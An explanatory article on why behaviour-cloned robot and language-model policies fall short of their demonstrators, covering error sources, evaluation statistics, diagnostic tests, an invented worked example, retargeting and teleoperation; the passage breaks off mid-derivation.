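# Why a learned policy fails to imitate a human demonstrator, and how the reason bears on which training objective is safe

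## What imitation learning is and where its errors come from

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a **demonstrator**, usually a human and sometimes another program, that already has the skill. For example, a person drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings at each moment and what the person did next. A training procedure then fits a rule that reproduces the person's actions from the sensor readings. Dean Pomerleau applied the idea to driving in 1988, and Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied it to helicopter flight in 2004.

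The usual argument for imitation learning, given in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), is that showing a robot how to grasp something is simple, while writing a numerical reward that leads to good grasping can be hard. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs such a reward and has the system try actions until it finds some that score well, whereas imitation learning needs neither the reward nor the trial and error.

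In a broad sense, most machine learning in recent decades is imitation. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that object recognisers copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though few people describe them that way. (Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.) A robot's mistakes, unlike an image labeller's, change what it sees next. If it knocks over a cup, it has to act in a scene with a knocked-over cup, whereas a labeller that takes a cat for a dog moves on to an unrelated photograph.

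### Policies, rollouts and behaviour cloning

A **policy** is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Many policies are probabilistic. Such a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in situation $s$, and the system draws its action from that distribution. For a robot arm, $s$ might be a camera image with a list of joint angles, and $a$ might be a motor command. A **rollout** is one run of the policy on its own from start to finish, and the **horizon**, $H$, is the number of decisions in it. An arm that receives ten commands a second for 30 seconds has a horizon of 300.

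The **policy class**, $\Pi$, is the set of all policies that a given model could represent with its inputs and outputs. In a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one policy in the class. The class depends on the network's size and architecture, and also on the robot's hardware. If the robot's only camera is black and white, no setting of the weights gives a policy that reacts to colour.

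**Behaviour cloning** is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) breaks it into four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss function that measures the discrepancy between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, and adjust the model's parameters to minimise the loss. This is ordinary supervised learning, with situations as the inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct outputs.

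Two losses cover most cases. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that drive among pedestrians, give them side by side. Where the actions are discrete (turn left, stop, open the gripper), the usual choice is the log loss over the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$L_{\log} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, the pair costs about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the pair costs about 4.6, and the cost grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Where the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the policy can output a single action $\pi(s)$, and the loss is the squared error:

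$$L_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Squared error penalizes a command that is ten degrees off a hundred times as much as one that is one degree off. The log loss equals squared error, up to constants, when the policy's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted action.

The log loss also has a reading that the later argument about safe objectives needs. Averaged over the actions of a demonstrator with policy $\pi^*$, it splits into two terms:

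$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^*}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = \text{Entropy}(\pi^*) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which training cannot change. Training can reduce only the second term, the **KL divergence**, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is why *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (2025), a paper on simulated robot control, states that minimising the log loss is equivalent to minimising this divergence. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the demonstrator first, the penalty is severe where the policy gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does, and much milder where the policy does something the demonstrator would not.

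Language models are trained by the same procedure. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the demonstrators are the writers of the training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the training formulas for both next-token prediction and log-loss behaviour cloning. Next-token prediction is log-loss behaviour cloning in which each action adds one token to the text.

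The user wants good rollouts, and a low loss on recordings is only a means to that end. Foster and colleagues measure the shortfall as $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and $J$ is a policy's expected total reward over a rollout, under a reward function that the learner never sees. Sources disagree on whether the demonstrator has to be good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behaviour cloning assumes an optimal expert. Foster and colleagues do not assume this, and their formulation is better. Under it, a robot that faithfully copies a clumsy demonstrator has a shortfall of zero, even if it is too clumsy to be useful.

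Because the reward is unknown, the learner has to guard against doing worse than the demonstrator under any possible reward function. Rohatgi and colleagues quantify this for settings where each situation includes a record of everything before it. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's largest possible shortfall against the demonstrator equals the total variation distance between their distributions of rollouts. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. A policy is therefore guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator under every reward function only if it produces the same rollouts with the same frequencies.

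### Three sources of error

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between the demonstrator's performance and the policy's to three forms of error. **Optimisation error** occurs when the policy class contains a better policy that training did not find. **Finite-sample error** comes from a limited number of demonstrations, which several quite different policies may fit about equally well. **Misspecification error** occurs when the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy.

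Much of the earlier theory left out the third by assuming *realizability*, which means that the demonstrator's policy lies in the class. Under that assumption, the learner could copy the demonstrator perfectly with enough data and computation. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues think the assumption is often false for physical machines, and they give persuasive examples. Human drivers read hand gestures at intersections that a car's perception may miss. A humanoid robot's body differs from a human's, so human motions do not transfer to it exactly. Even **teleoperation**, in which a human records demonstrations by controlling the robot's own body remotely, leaves a gap, because manufacturing imperfections and wear make robots of the same model slightly different from one another, and each robot changes as it wears.

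An inequality from Rohatgi and colleagues shows why the third error behaves unlike the other two. They look for training methods that satisfy

$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) \;+\; \varepsilon^2_{\text{stat}}(n)$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance between two distributions of rollouts, which is also zero when they are identical, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The minimum is the squared distance from the demonstrator to the nearest policy in the class. The factor $C$, which is at least 1, allows for a training method that does worse than that nearest policy. The last term is the finite-sample error. There is no term for optimisation error because the analysis assumes that training carries out its search exactly.

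Under realizability, the minimum is zero. For log-loss behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues bound the remaining squared distance by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The squared distance can be at most 2. With a million policies and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 0.034 for a thousand demonstrations and 0.0034 for ten thousand.

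Unlimited computation would eliminate optimisation error, because the learner could search the whole class, and unlimited data would drive the last term to zero. The minimum would not change, because it depends only on the demonstrator and the class. Any procedure that must return a member of the class will therefore end up at least that far from the demonstrator.

Suppose an officer at a junction waves drivers through half the time and stops them the other half, and the car's sensors cannot tell the two gestures apart. The demonstrator can see the gesture and responds correctly every time. The policy receives the same observation in both cases, so it must give the same distribution of actions in both. With enough recordings, it learns to go half the time, which matches how often the demonstrator goes. It therefore does the wrong thing half the time, and more recordings would make its estimate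 of that frequency more precise without reducing the error.

Both papers call misspecification error "irreducible", but this is true only for a fixed class. Engineers can change the class by using a larger network, a better camera or a different arm. Training the same model for longer does not reduce misspecification, but spending the same computing budget on a larger model may remove part of it.

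Nor does every misspecified robot have to perform badly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse an algorithm for **inverse reinforcement learning**, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. With unlimited demonstrations, they bound the shortfall by

$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{R}|}{m}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the inaccuracy of the policy search, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate rewards and $m$ the number of training rounds. More practice in the environment shrinks the second term and more rounds shrink the third. The first is the misspecification term, and it stays. But $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not measure how exactly the policy can copy the demonstrator's actions. It compares the best improvement that any action at all could bring, in the situations the demonstrator visits, with the best improvement that a policy in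 the class could bring. A robot that does the job differently and equally well can have a small $\epsilon_\Pi$, even though an exact copy is out of its reach.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Training scores the policy in situations that the demonstrator reached, but in a rollout the policy's own actions determine which situations come next. This difference is called **distribution shift**, or covariate shift, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists it among the main obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies.

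Any of the three causes could make a car steer slightly too far to the right: the search may have stopped too early, the recordings may include too few bends of that kind, or the camera may not capture the lane marking. In each case, the car is soon near the verge, where the demonstrator never drove and no recordings were made. The policy's next command is less reliable than the last, so the error can grow over the rollout.

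This kind of distribution shift begins only after the policy makes a mistake, so it is not a fourth source of error. Shift can also come from outside, as when someone moves the robot to a kitchen unlike any in the recordings. A policy that made no mistakes in the demonstrator's setting may then fail at the first step. In either case, a policy that was very nearly right can fail badly, so the size of the final failure is weak evidence of the size of the error that began it.

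A misspecified policy has to make some mistakes, and recordings of a competent demonstrator do not show which mistakes are minor and which lead to failure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that the learner must interact with the environment to find out.

### Shah's list

The same causes came up in plainer words in a 2019 online discussion of *Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital. The essay's main example is a robot that cannot stack blocks as fast as its human teacher, and one participant asked what was stopping it. If the obstacle was physical, the essay seemed to have dealt with it already by having the human operate the robot by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the robot's. If the obstacle was that the model lacked the capacity to represent the human's policy, the participant doubted that this would be a big issue.

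Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered with an open-ended list of reasons why a robot might be unable to learn the correct policy even though its action space (the actions available to it) permits that policy. The model may have too little capacity. There may be too little training data. Training may get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, even though better ones exist. Or the robot may have learned from **play data**, recordings of interaction with objects made without a set task, and never have seen anything like the human policy.

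Three of these fit the division directly. Too little capacity is misspecification, too little data is finite-sample error, and a local optimum is optimisation error. Play data are harder to classify. The bounds above assume that the recordings show the demonstrator doing the task, and if the play never includes the task, the number of relevant demonstrations is zero. This is the limiting case of finite-sample error, but collecting more data may not fix it, because a thousand more hours of the same play may still include no relevant demonstrations. It is better to treat it as distribution shift that exists before the robot's first action.

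Shah's condition concerned only actions, so his list leaves out what the robot cannot see or know. He expected some such differences between human and robot to remain even under teleoperation. He also granted that not every item on his list would produce the failure in Christiano's example, so it matters which cause is at work. It also matters for the repair, since addressing the wrong cause may not help.

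| Cause | What would remove it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot sense or do what the human can (misspecification) | Different sensors or a different body | More demonstrations, longer training |
| The model is too small (misspecification) | A larger model, or one of a better form | More demonstrations, longer training of the same model |
| Too few demonstrations (finite-sample error) | More demonstrations of the task | Longer training on the same recordings |
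| Training settled on a poor solution (optimisation error) | A better search, or a fresh start | As a rule, more recordings of the same kind |
| Play data contain nothing like the task (distribution shift from the outset) | Recordings of the task itself | More hours of the same play |
| The policy's own mistakes lead it off the demonstrator's path (distribution shift) | Demonstrations of how to recover, or removal of the first mistake | More recordings of the usual path, if the first mistake remains |

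## How to measure the gap and tell the causes apart

The diagnosis starts by measuring the success rates of the policy and the demonstrator on the same robot, with the same starting positions and time limit. At first, the lighting and objects should match those in the recordings, because different conditions can cause failures of their own and would make every later test harder to interpret.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 22 of 40 rollouts. The observed rate is 55 per cent, but the same policy could easily score 20 or 25 in the next 40. The Wilson score interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its ends are

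$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95 per cent interval. For 22 successes in 40 trials, it runs from 40 to 69 per cent. If the human succeeds in 39 of 40 attempts with the same arm, the human's interval runs from 87 to just under 100 per cent. The gap is then 42.5 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts it between about 25 and 58.

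Ten rollouts are too few for most comparisons. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket with an arm that costs a few hundred dollars, and scored 1,340 rollouts. Twelve times, he tested a trained policy twice on the same ten ball placements. The two scores differed by two successes on average, and the outcome changed on 40 of the 120 placements. Two sets of ten have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with 40 rollouts of each policy, a difference in success rate below about 25 percentage points could still be due to chance.

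People often compare two policies by checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test for a difference. The intervals for 22 of 40 and 32 of 40 successes are 40 to 69 and 65 to 90 per cent, so they overlap. But if the two policies had the same success rate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) gives the same warning. The team tested robot policies that learn many tasks at once, with 50 real rollouts for each task, policy and condition. The policies ran in random order, and the evaluators, who did not know which one was running, used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places.

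The team also used a sequential test, which lets researchers check the results after every trial while keeping the false positive rate below 5 per cent. With an ordinary test, someone who checks after each rollout and stops at the first favourable result will too often find a difference that isn't there. The team concluded that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) had already criticised evaluations for often giving a success rate with little about the conditions, the number of trials or the types of failure, and typically no statistics.

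The interval for 22 of 40 describes one trained policy. A second training run on the same data would give different weights and perhaps a different success rate. The Toyota team writes this as

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{data}) = \int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success} \mid w)\; p_{\text{train}}(w \mid \text{data})\, dw$$

where $w$ stands for the weights. Forty rollouts estimate the first factor for a single $w$. To find out whether a training method works, a developer has to train several policies and test each one. The team admits that its own intervals leave out the second factor, because covering it would have cost too much.

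It also helps to record how far each failed rollout got, because a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between different faults. Cowling recorded whether the arm started, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it. With 12 demonstrations, one kind of policy closed its gripper away from the ball in 47 of 60 rollouts. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it. With 100 or 200, it reached the ball in 119 of 120 rollouts.

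### Why low prediction error does not establish success

Each rollout takes minutes, and someone has to reset the scene by hand, so developers would like to score a policy on recordings instead. They usually withhold some demonstrations from training and measure how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in them. This measure, the **validation loss**, is a poor guide to how a robot will perform, though it is a sensible way to choose between models in most of machine learning.

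Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, showed this in simulation, where they could run 50 rollouts at regular intervals during training. They tried choosing a version of each policy without rollouts, either by taking the one with the lowest validation loss or by taking the last one. The versions chosen in these two ways did between 10 and 100 per cent worse than the best. Some of that shortfall is luck, since if 30 equally good versions each succeed half the time, the highest score over 50 rollouts each will typically be about 64 per cent. But this kind of luck cannot explain cases where the chosen version never succeeds and another version does.

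Cowling's follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), compared prediction error on 25 withheld demonstrations with success in 930 of the real rollouts. Of the four kinds of policy it covers, ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task from scratch. ACT predicts 100 actions at a time, and Diffusion Policy turns random noise into actions step by step. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, start from models already trained on large collections of robot data. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce, since more demonstrations improve both. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, there was no correlation between error and success.

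Across the kinds of policy, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because errors grow with distance into the future and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. The fair comparison is between SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, both scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73 per cent.

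Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which the arm never moved, which made up 47 per cent of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96 per cent of Diffusion Policy's. The policies probably learned to stay still in the starting pose because the demonstrations opened with a few seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. Testing on withheld demonstrations cannot reveal this fault, because the demonstrator always moves in the end, and a policy that stays still even scores well on the idle opening frames. When Cowling cut those frames from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rate rose from 5 to 49 per cent, while its validation scores became slightly worse.

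Cowling's results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the recordings, but the fault is not limited to that arm. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, the robot stayed in its initial pose in 89 of 200 rollouts. The team had already removed the idle periods at the start of that task's recordings, but not from the larger dataset the model first trained on.

No measure of prediction error can replace the 40 rollouts, but such measures still have uses. Among the SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm did start, prediction error predicted success well (a rank correlation of −0.81). It can also show when training has stopped helping, provided the developer measures the error of the actions the policy finally outputs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of their actions fell by up to 29 per cent, because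 the loss measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted actions, not how accurate its final output is. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) proposes counting only the errors in the parts of a task that matter, and finds that this tracks rollouts better than the plain average does. It also notes that the measure can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way the demonstrator never used.

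### Tests that separate the causes

Each test below changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The tests of the learner's body and senses come first, because training cannot fix problems with either.

To test whether the robot's body can do the task, a developer puts the objects where they were at the start of a recording and sends the arm the recorded commands through the same software that carries out the policy's commands. If the arm completes the task, its body is capable of it and the software handles units and scaling correctly. Scaling errors do occur. After its evaluations, the Toyota team found that a coding error had scaled some of its training data with another dataset's parameters.

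A failed replay is harder to interpret than a successful one because the recorded commands cannot adjust to changes in the scene. If the ball is a centimetre from its old position, the gripper may miss it even though the arm works properly. Comparing the arm's path with the recorded path helps to distinguish a misplaced ball from a faulty arm. Replay also leaves out the pauses in which a policy computes its next actions. In Cowling's trials, $\pi_{0.5}$ stalled the arm for 0.17 seconds at each new batch of actions, and he did not test whether these pauses caused any failures.

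To test whether the policy's senses are limiting it, the human drives the robot again while watching a screen that shows only what the policy receives, at the same resolution and frame rate. For $\pi_{0.5}$, that would mean two images of 224 by 224 pixels. The operator must also feel no resistance through the controls. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot that brings a peg close to a hole but, without a sense of touch, cannot insert it as deftly as a person could. If the human succeeds less often than before, even after some practice with the screen, the policy's inputs lack something needed for the task.

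A human's good score at the screen is weaker evidence, because the human remembers earlier images and the policy may not. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that in 90 simulated tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current image did. A policy that receives only the current image therefore lacks information that the human had a moment earlier.

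Training a policy with one more sensor, instead of testing the human, changes what the network has to learn as well as what it can see. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a real robot's success rate at moving a can fell from 73 to 43 per cent without its wrist camera. But when they gave extra readings of joint positions and speeds to simulated policies that already knew where the objects were, success rates fell by 49 to 88 per cent of their previous level. They suspect that the networks overfitted to information they did not need.

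The next test is to train the network on ten demonstrations until it reproduces their actions almost exactly. A network that cannot do this is too small, has a fault in its training, or was given recordings that show different actions after nearly identical images. Passing the test rules out only gross faults. Cowling's ACT policies fitted their training data best with only 12 demonstrations, yet those policies succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts. The test also cannot detect that the network lacks a sense the demonstrator used, because the network can memorise which actions follow some irrelevant detail in each recording. If the network fits ten demonstrations but not the full set, it may be too small or need longer training.

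If a larger network fits the demonstrations and succeeds where a smaller one failed, that doesn't show which of those two causes was responsible. The smaller network may have been unable to represent a good policy. But larger networks are also often easier to train, so the same result can appear when the smaller network could have represented a good policy that training never found.

Cowling first adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ by training a small set of added weights, equal to 0.07 per cent of the whole model, and it succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. When he trained 16.7 per cent of the weights instead, it succeeded in 130 of 200. The difference could reflect a shortage of capacity, but Cowling's reading is that training had under-fitted the small set. One trial with 100 demonstrations supports him, though it is thin evidence. In that trial, the small set went from 0 to 5 successes in 10 when he raised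 the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold. A network that fails repeatedly may still be large enough, and a single success by any training method would prove it. A developer should therefore vary the learning rate and the length of training before blaming size.

Retraining from other seeds tests for optimisation error more directly. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If the scores of policies from different seeds differ by more than the rollout noise, training is reaching solutions of different quality. Four of Cowling's SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10. The scores differed mainly because some policies seldom started.

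Policies trained with different random seeds may act differently because optimization failed in some runs, or because the demonstrations are consistent with several policies, which is finite-sample error. Training error helps to distinguish the two. A policy that fits the demonstrations worse than the others suggests failed optimization, while policies that fit equally well but act differently suggest too little data. If all the runs start from the same pretrained weights, similar behavior is only weak evidence that optimization succeeded, because they may all end in the same poor solution.

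To test for a shortage of data, a developer can train on a quarter, a half and all of the existing demonstrations before paying for new ones. If the success rate is still rising at the full set, more demonstrations will probably help, but extrapolating the curve is risky. In Cowling's trials, ACT succeeded in 1, 11, 18, 37 and 35 rollouts out of 40 as the number of demonstrations grew from 12 to 200, and on average each doubling multiplied its odds of success by 3.9. Extending that trend from 100 demonstrations to 200 would have predicted a success rate of about 98 per cent, but the measured rate was 88 per cent.

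The number of training steps can also distort the curve. Cowling kept it fixed, so each doubling of the data halved the number of passes over it. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the number of passes fell from 31 to about 2, and success stayed near 70 per cent from 25 demonstrations onwards. The flat curve could mean that more data had stopped helping or that training had become too short to benefit from it. Keeping the number of passes constant avoids the problem.

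The last test is for distribution shift. The developer puts the arm and the objects into a state from the middle of a recording and lets the policy continue. If the policy does well from there but badly from the beginning, its own earlier actions are probably taking it into situations that the demonstrations do not cover. But the start of the task may simply be harder. SmolVLA with 200 demonstrations succeeded in 15 of the 21 rollouts in which the arm moved at all, so starting mid-task would have hidden its main fault, which was failing to move. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to that point. The cause there is the humanoid's body, which is another reason to do the replay first. On a real robot, the arm also begins this test at rest, but it was moving in the recording.

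### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a robot arm has to pick up a mug and hang it on a hook. An operator standing beside the table with a clear view recorded 100 demonstrations by teleoperation. The policy receives images from a single overhead camera. It succeeds in 22 of 40 rollouts, and the operator succeeds in 39 of 40 on the same placements.

The developers note where the 18 failures happened. In 10 the gripper missed the mug, and in 8 the arm held the mug but missed the hook. The policy picks up the mug in 30 of 40 rollouts (75 per cent) and hangs it in 22 of those 30 (73 per cent). They then run the tests in order.

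| Test | Picks up the mug | Hangs it, once picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 20 recordings | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Operator sees only the policy's camera image | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Network four times as large | 31 of 40 | 22 of 31 |
| Three more seeds | 28, 31 and 29 of 40 | 21 of 28, 22 of 31, 21 of 29 |
| 25 demonstrations | 16 of 40 | 11 of 16 |
| 50 demonstrations | 24 of 40 | 17 of 24 |
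| Start with the mug in the gripper, in recorded states | not applicable | 29 of 40 |

The replay shows that the body can do the task, and the operator's result shows that something is missing from the image. The operator failed once in 40 attempts with a clear view and nine times with the policy's camera, always at the hook. If the view made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The footage shows that the mug hides the tip of the hook from the overhead camera just before contact, which explains the difference.

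The same network also fits ten demonstrations almost exactly, so training has no major fault. The larger network and the other seeds perform about as well as the original. With 40 rollouts each, a modest effect is still possible. For example, the interval for how the larger network changes success at picking up the mug runs from 16 points worse to 21 points better. The developers consider these causes unlikely and set them aside.

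More training data helps the policy pick up the mug but not hang it. With the same number of passes over each training set, failures to pick up the mug fall from 60 to 40 to 25 per cent as the data double, while success at the hook stays near 70 per cent. Starting with the mug already in the gripper does not improve success at the hook either, so the approach does not cause the failures there. The policy does about as well at the hook as the operator does with the same image.

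The diagnosis is two causes, one for each stage. The policy misses the mug because it has too few demonstrations, and misses the hook because it cannot see it. If the trend holds, 200 demonstrations would raise the pick-up rate to about 84 per cent. Overall success is the product of the two stages, so the developers can estimate what each repair would bring:

- more data alone: 0.84 × 0.73, or about 61 per cent
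- a clear view alone: 0.75 × 0.975, or about 73 per cent
- both: 0.84 × 0.975, or about 82 per cent

If they had doubled the data and looked only at overall success, they would have been comparing success rates of 55 and 61 per cent. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent reliability takes about a thousand rollouts of each policy, so after 40 they would probably have concluded that data were not the problem. If they had counted only the pick-ups, about 300 rollouts of each policy would have been enough. They should add the camera first anyway, because demonstrations recorded without it would lack the images that the new policy needs.

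## When the robot's body, senses or knowledge differ from the human's

In the worked diagnosis, the camera lacked a view of the hook, and neither more demonstrations nor a larger network could have supplied it. They also cannot supply a joint the robot does not have, or a fact that appears nowhere in a language model's training.

A learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's cannot perform the demonstrator's action. If only its senses differ, it could perform the action but does not receive the signal the demonstrator uses to decide when to act. A difference in knowledge has much the same effect, except that the missing signal is a fact or intention in the demonstrator's head.

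### The body

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that learns basketball from people but cannot jump high enough to dunk. It should make a layup instead, even if no demonstration contains one. Christiano's block-stacking robot has a similar problem because it cannot move as fast as the human.

Humanoids often learn from recordings of human movement, which engineers first have to convert into movements of the robot. This step is called **retargeting**. The software pairs each human body part with a robot part and scales the human's positions to the robot's size. It then searches for joint angles $q$ that bring the robot's parts close to those positions:

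$$\min_{q}\ \sum_b \lVert p_b^{\text{target}} - p_b(q)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q^- \le q \le q^+$$

The bounds $q^-$ and $q^+$ are the joint limits. If the human's pose lies outside them, the software uses a nearby pose the robot can reach. It does this frame by frame, so the resulting motion may be physically impossible, for example with feet that slide or sink into the floor. Reinforcement learning in simulation then trains a policy to follow the converted motion.

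In *Retargeting Matters* (2025), Araújo, Ze and colleagues measured how much the conversion matters. They converted 21 human motions, lasting from 5 seconds to 2 minutes, for the Unitree G1 humanoid using three methods (PHC, ProtoMotions and GMR). For a fourth version, they used Unitree's own conversions, made by an undisclosed method. They trained a separate policy on each version with the same software. A rollout succeeded if the robot finished the motion without falling or straying too far from the intended height and orientation. For 14 of the motions, the success rate was above 98 per cent with every conversion. The table shows the clearest exceptions, with success rates over 100 rollouts in a second simulator that imitates real deployment.

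| Motion | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree's own data | Fault in the worst conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Body sinks into the floor |
| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% | Legs pass through each other |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | Waist angle jumps suddenly |

The robot could perform all three motions, since at least one conversion of each gave 100 per cent success. The failures came from the conversion, although one could easily mistake them for limits of the robot's body. The starting pose also caused failures. Success with the PHC version of one turning motion rose from 14 to 100 per cent when the reference began 49 frames later, at a pose the robot could safely reach.

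These results are limited because the team tested its own method, GMR, in simulation and on motions that involved no objects. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) has since compared a newer method with GMR and ProtoMotions over 4,096 trials per motion, and reports that the newer method had competitive success rates and similar or lower tracking errors. So for walking, running and dancing, careful conversion removes most of the difficulty. Handling objects is harder because the hands also have to apply the right force.

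### What teleoperation removes and what it leaves

Teleoperation avoids retargeting because the human controls the robot's own joints. Every demonstration is therefore a motion that the arm has already performed at the demonstrated speed.

The developer still has to decide which recorded signal the policy should copy, because the arm does not go exactly where the operator sends it. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with low-cost arms in *Mind the Gap*. To press a stiff microwave button, the operator commands a position behind the button. The arm stops at the surface, and its motors keep pushing because it has not reached that position. A policy trained to reproduce the arm's measured positions touched the button without pressing it and failed in all 20 rollouts, while a policy trained on the operator's commands succeeded in 18 of 20. Similarly, measured finger positions record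 the width of a plug but not how hard the gripper squeezes it. A policy trained on them let the plug slip and inserted it in none of 20 rollouts, compared with 19 of 20 for a policy trained on commands.

In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026), software adjusted the operator's commands to regulate force before the robot carried them out. The policy trained on the raw commands never completed a lift, and the best policy copied the adjusted commands. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above fit the rule that a policy should copy the command the motor controller received.

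Wear is a harder problem, because it changes what a given command does. Xu and colleagues attached an unexpected 500-gram weight to the arm, though they did not test wear itself. They compared a policy that received only the arm's positions with one that also received the commands and could detect when the arm was lagging. They trained both policies on the normal arm in one scene and the weighted arm in another. When they tested the normal arm in the scene where it had been weighted, the policy without the commands succeeded in 0 of 10 rollouts, and the policy with them succeeded in 10 of 10. The policy without the commands had probably learned to compensate for the weight whenever it saw that scene.

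Many teleoperation systems also give the operator little sense of touch. Stanford's lecture slides *Imitation Learning* describe a two-armed system costing under $20,000 in which the operator feels only the weight of the controlling arm. *PACE* (2026) isolated the effect of force feedback by switching it on and off with the same operator, device and task. With feedback, contact forces were steadier and more similar across demonstrations. When a connector had only 0.1 millimetres of clearance, the operator could feel misalignment as a slight sideways force before the connector jammed.

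A lack of force feedback during demonstrations may make the learned policy worse without lowering the operator's own success rate. In a simulated lifting task in *ACE-F* (2025), operators did about as well without force feedback as with it, but the policy trained on demonstrations with feedback did significantly better than the one trained on demonstrations without it.

Operators also use information that the policy never receives. In Xu and colleagues' recordings, the operators looked from the side when the plug hid the socket, and they knew the masses of objects that looked identical. The learner can still predict what the human would do from the sensor readings it has, so Christiano's essay on Arbital treats such extra inputs as a minor problem. But a good prediction of what the human would do can still be a bad action for the robot to take.

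### What a policy does without the cue

Suppose that the demonstrator sees a cue $c$, equal to 0 or 1, and the policy sees only the observation $o$. Among the recordings with that observation, the cue is 1 in a fraction $p$. The recorded actions are then a mixture, and log loss is lowest when the policy reproduces their frequencies:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) = p\,\pi^*(a \mid o, c{=}1) + (1-p)\,\pi^*(a \mid o, c{=}0)$$

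If the demonstrator always does one thing when $c=1$ and another when $c=0$, the loss cannot fall below

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

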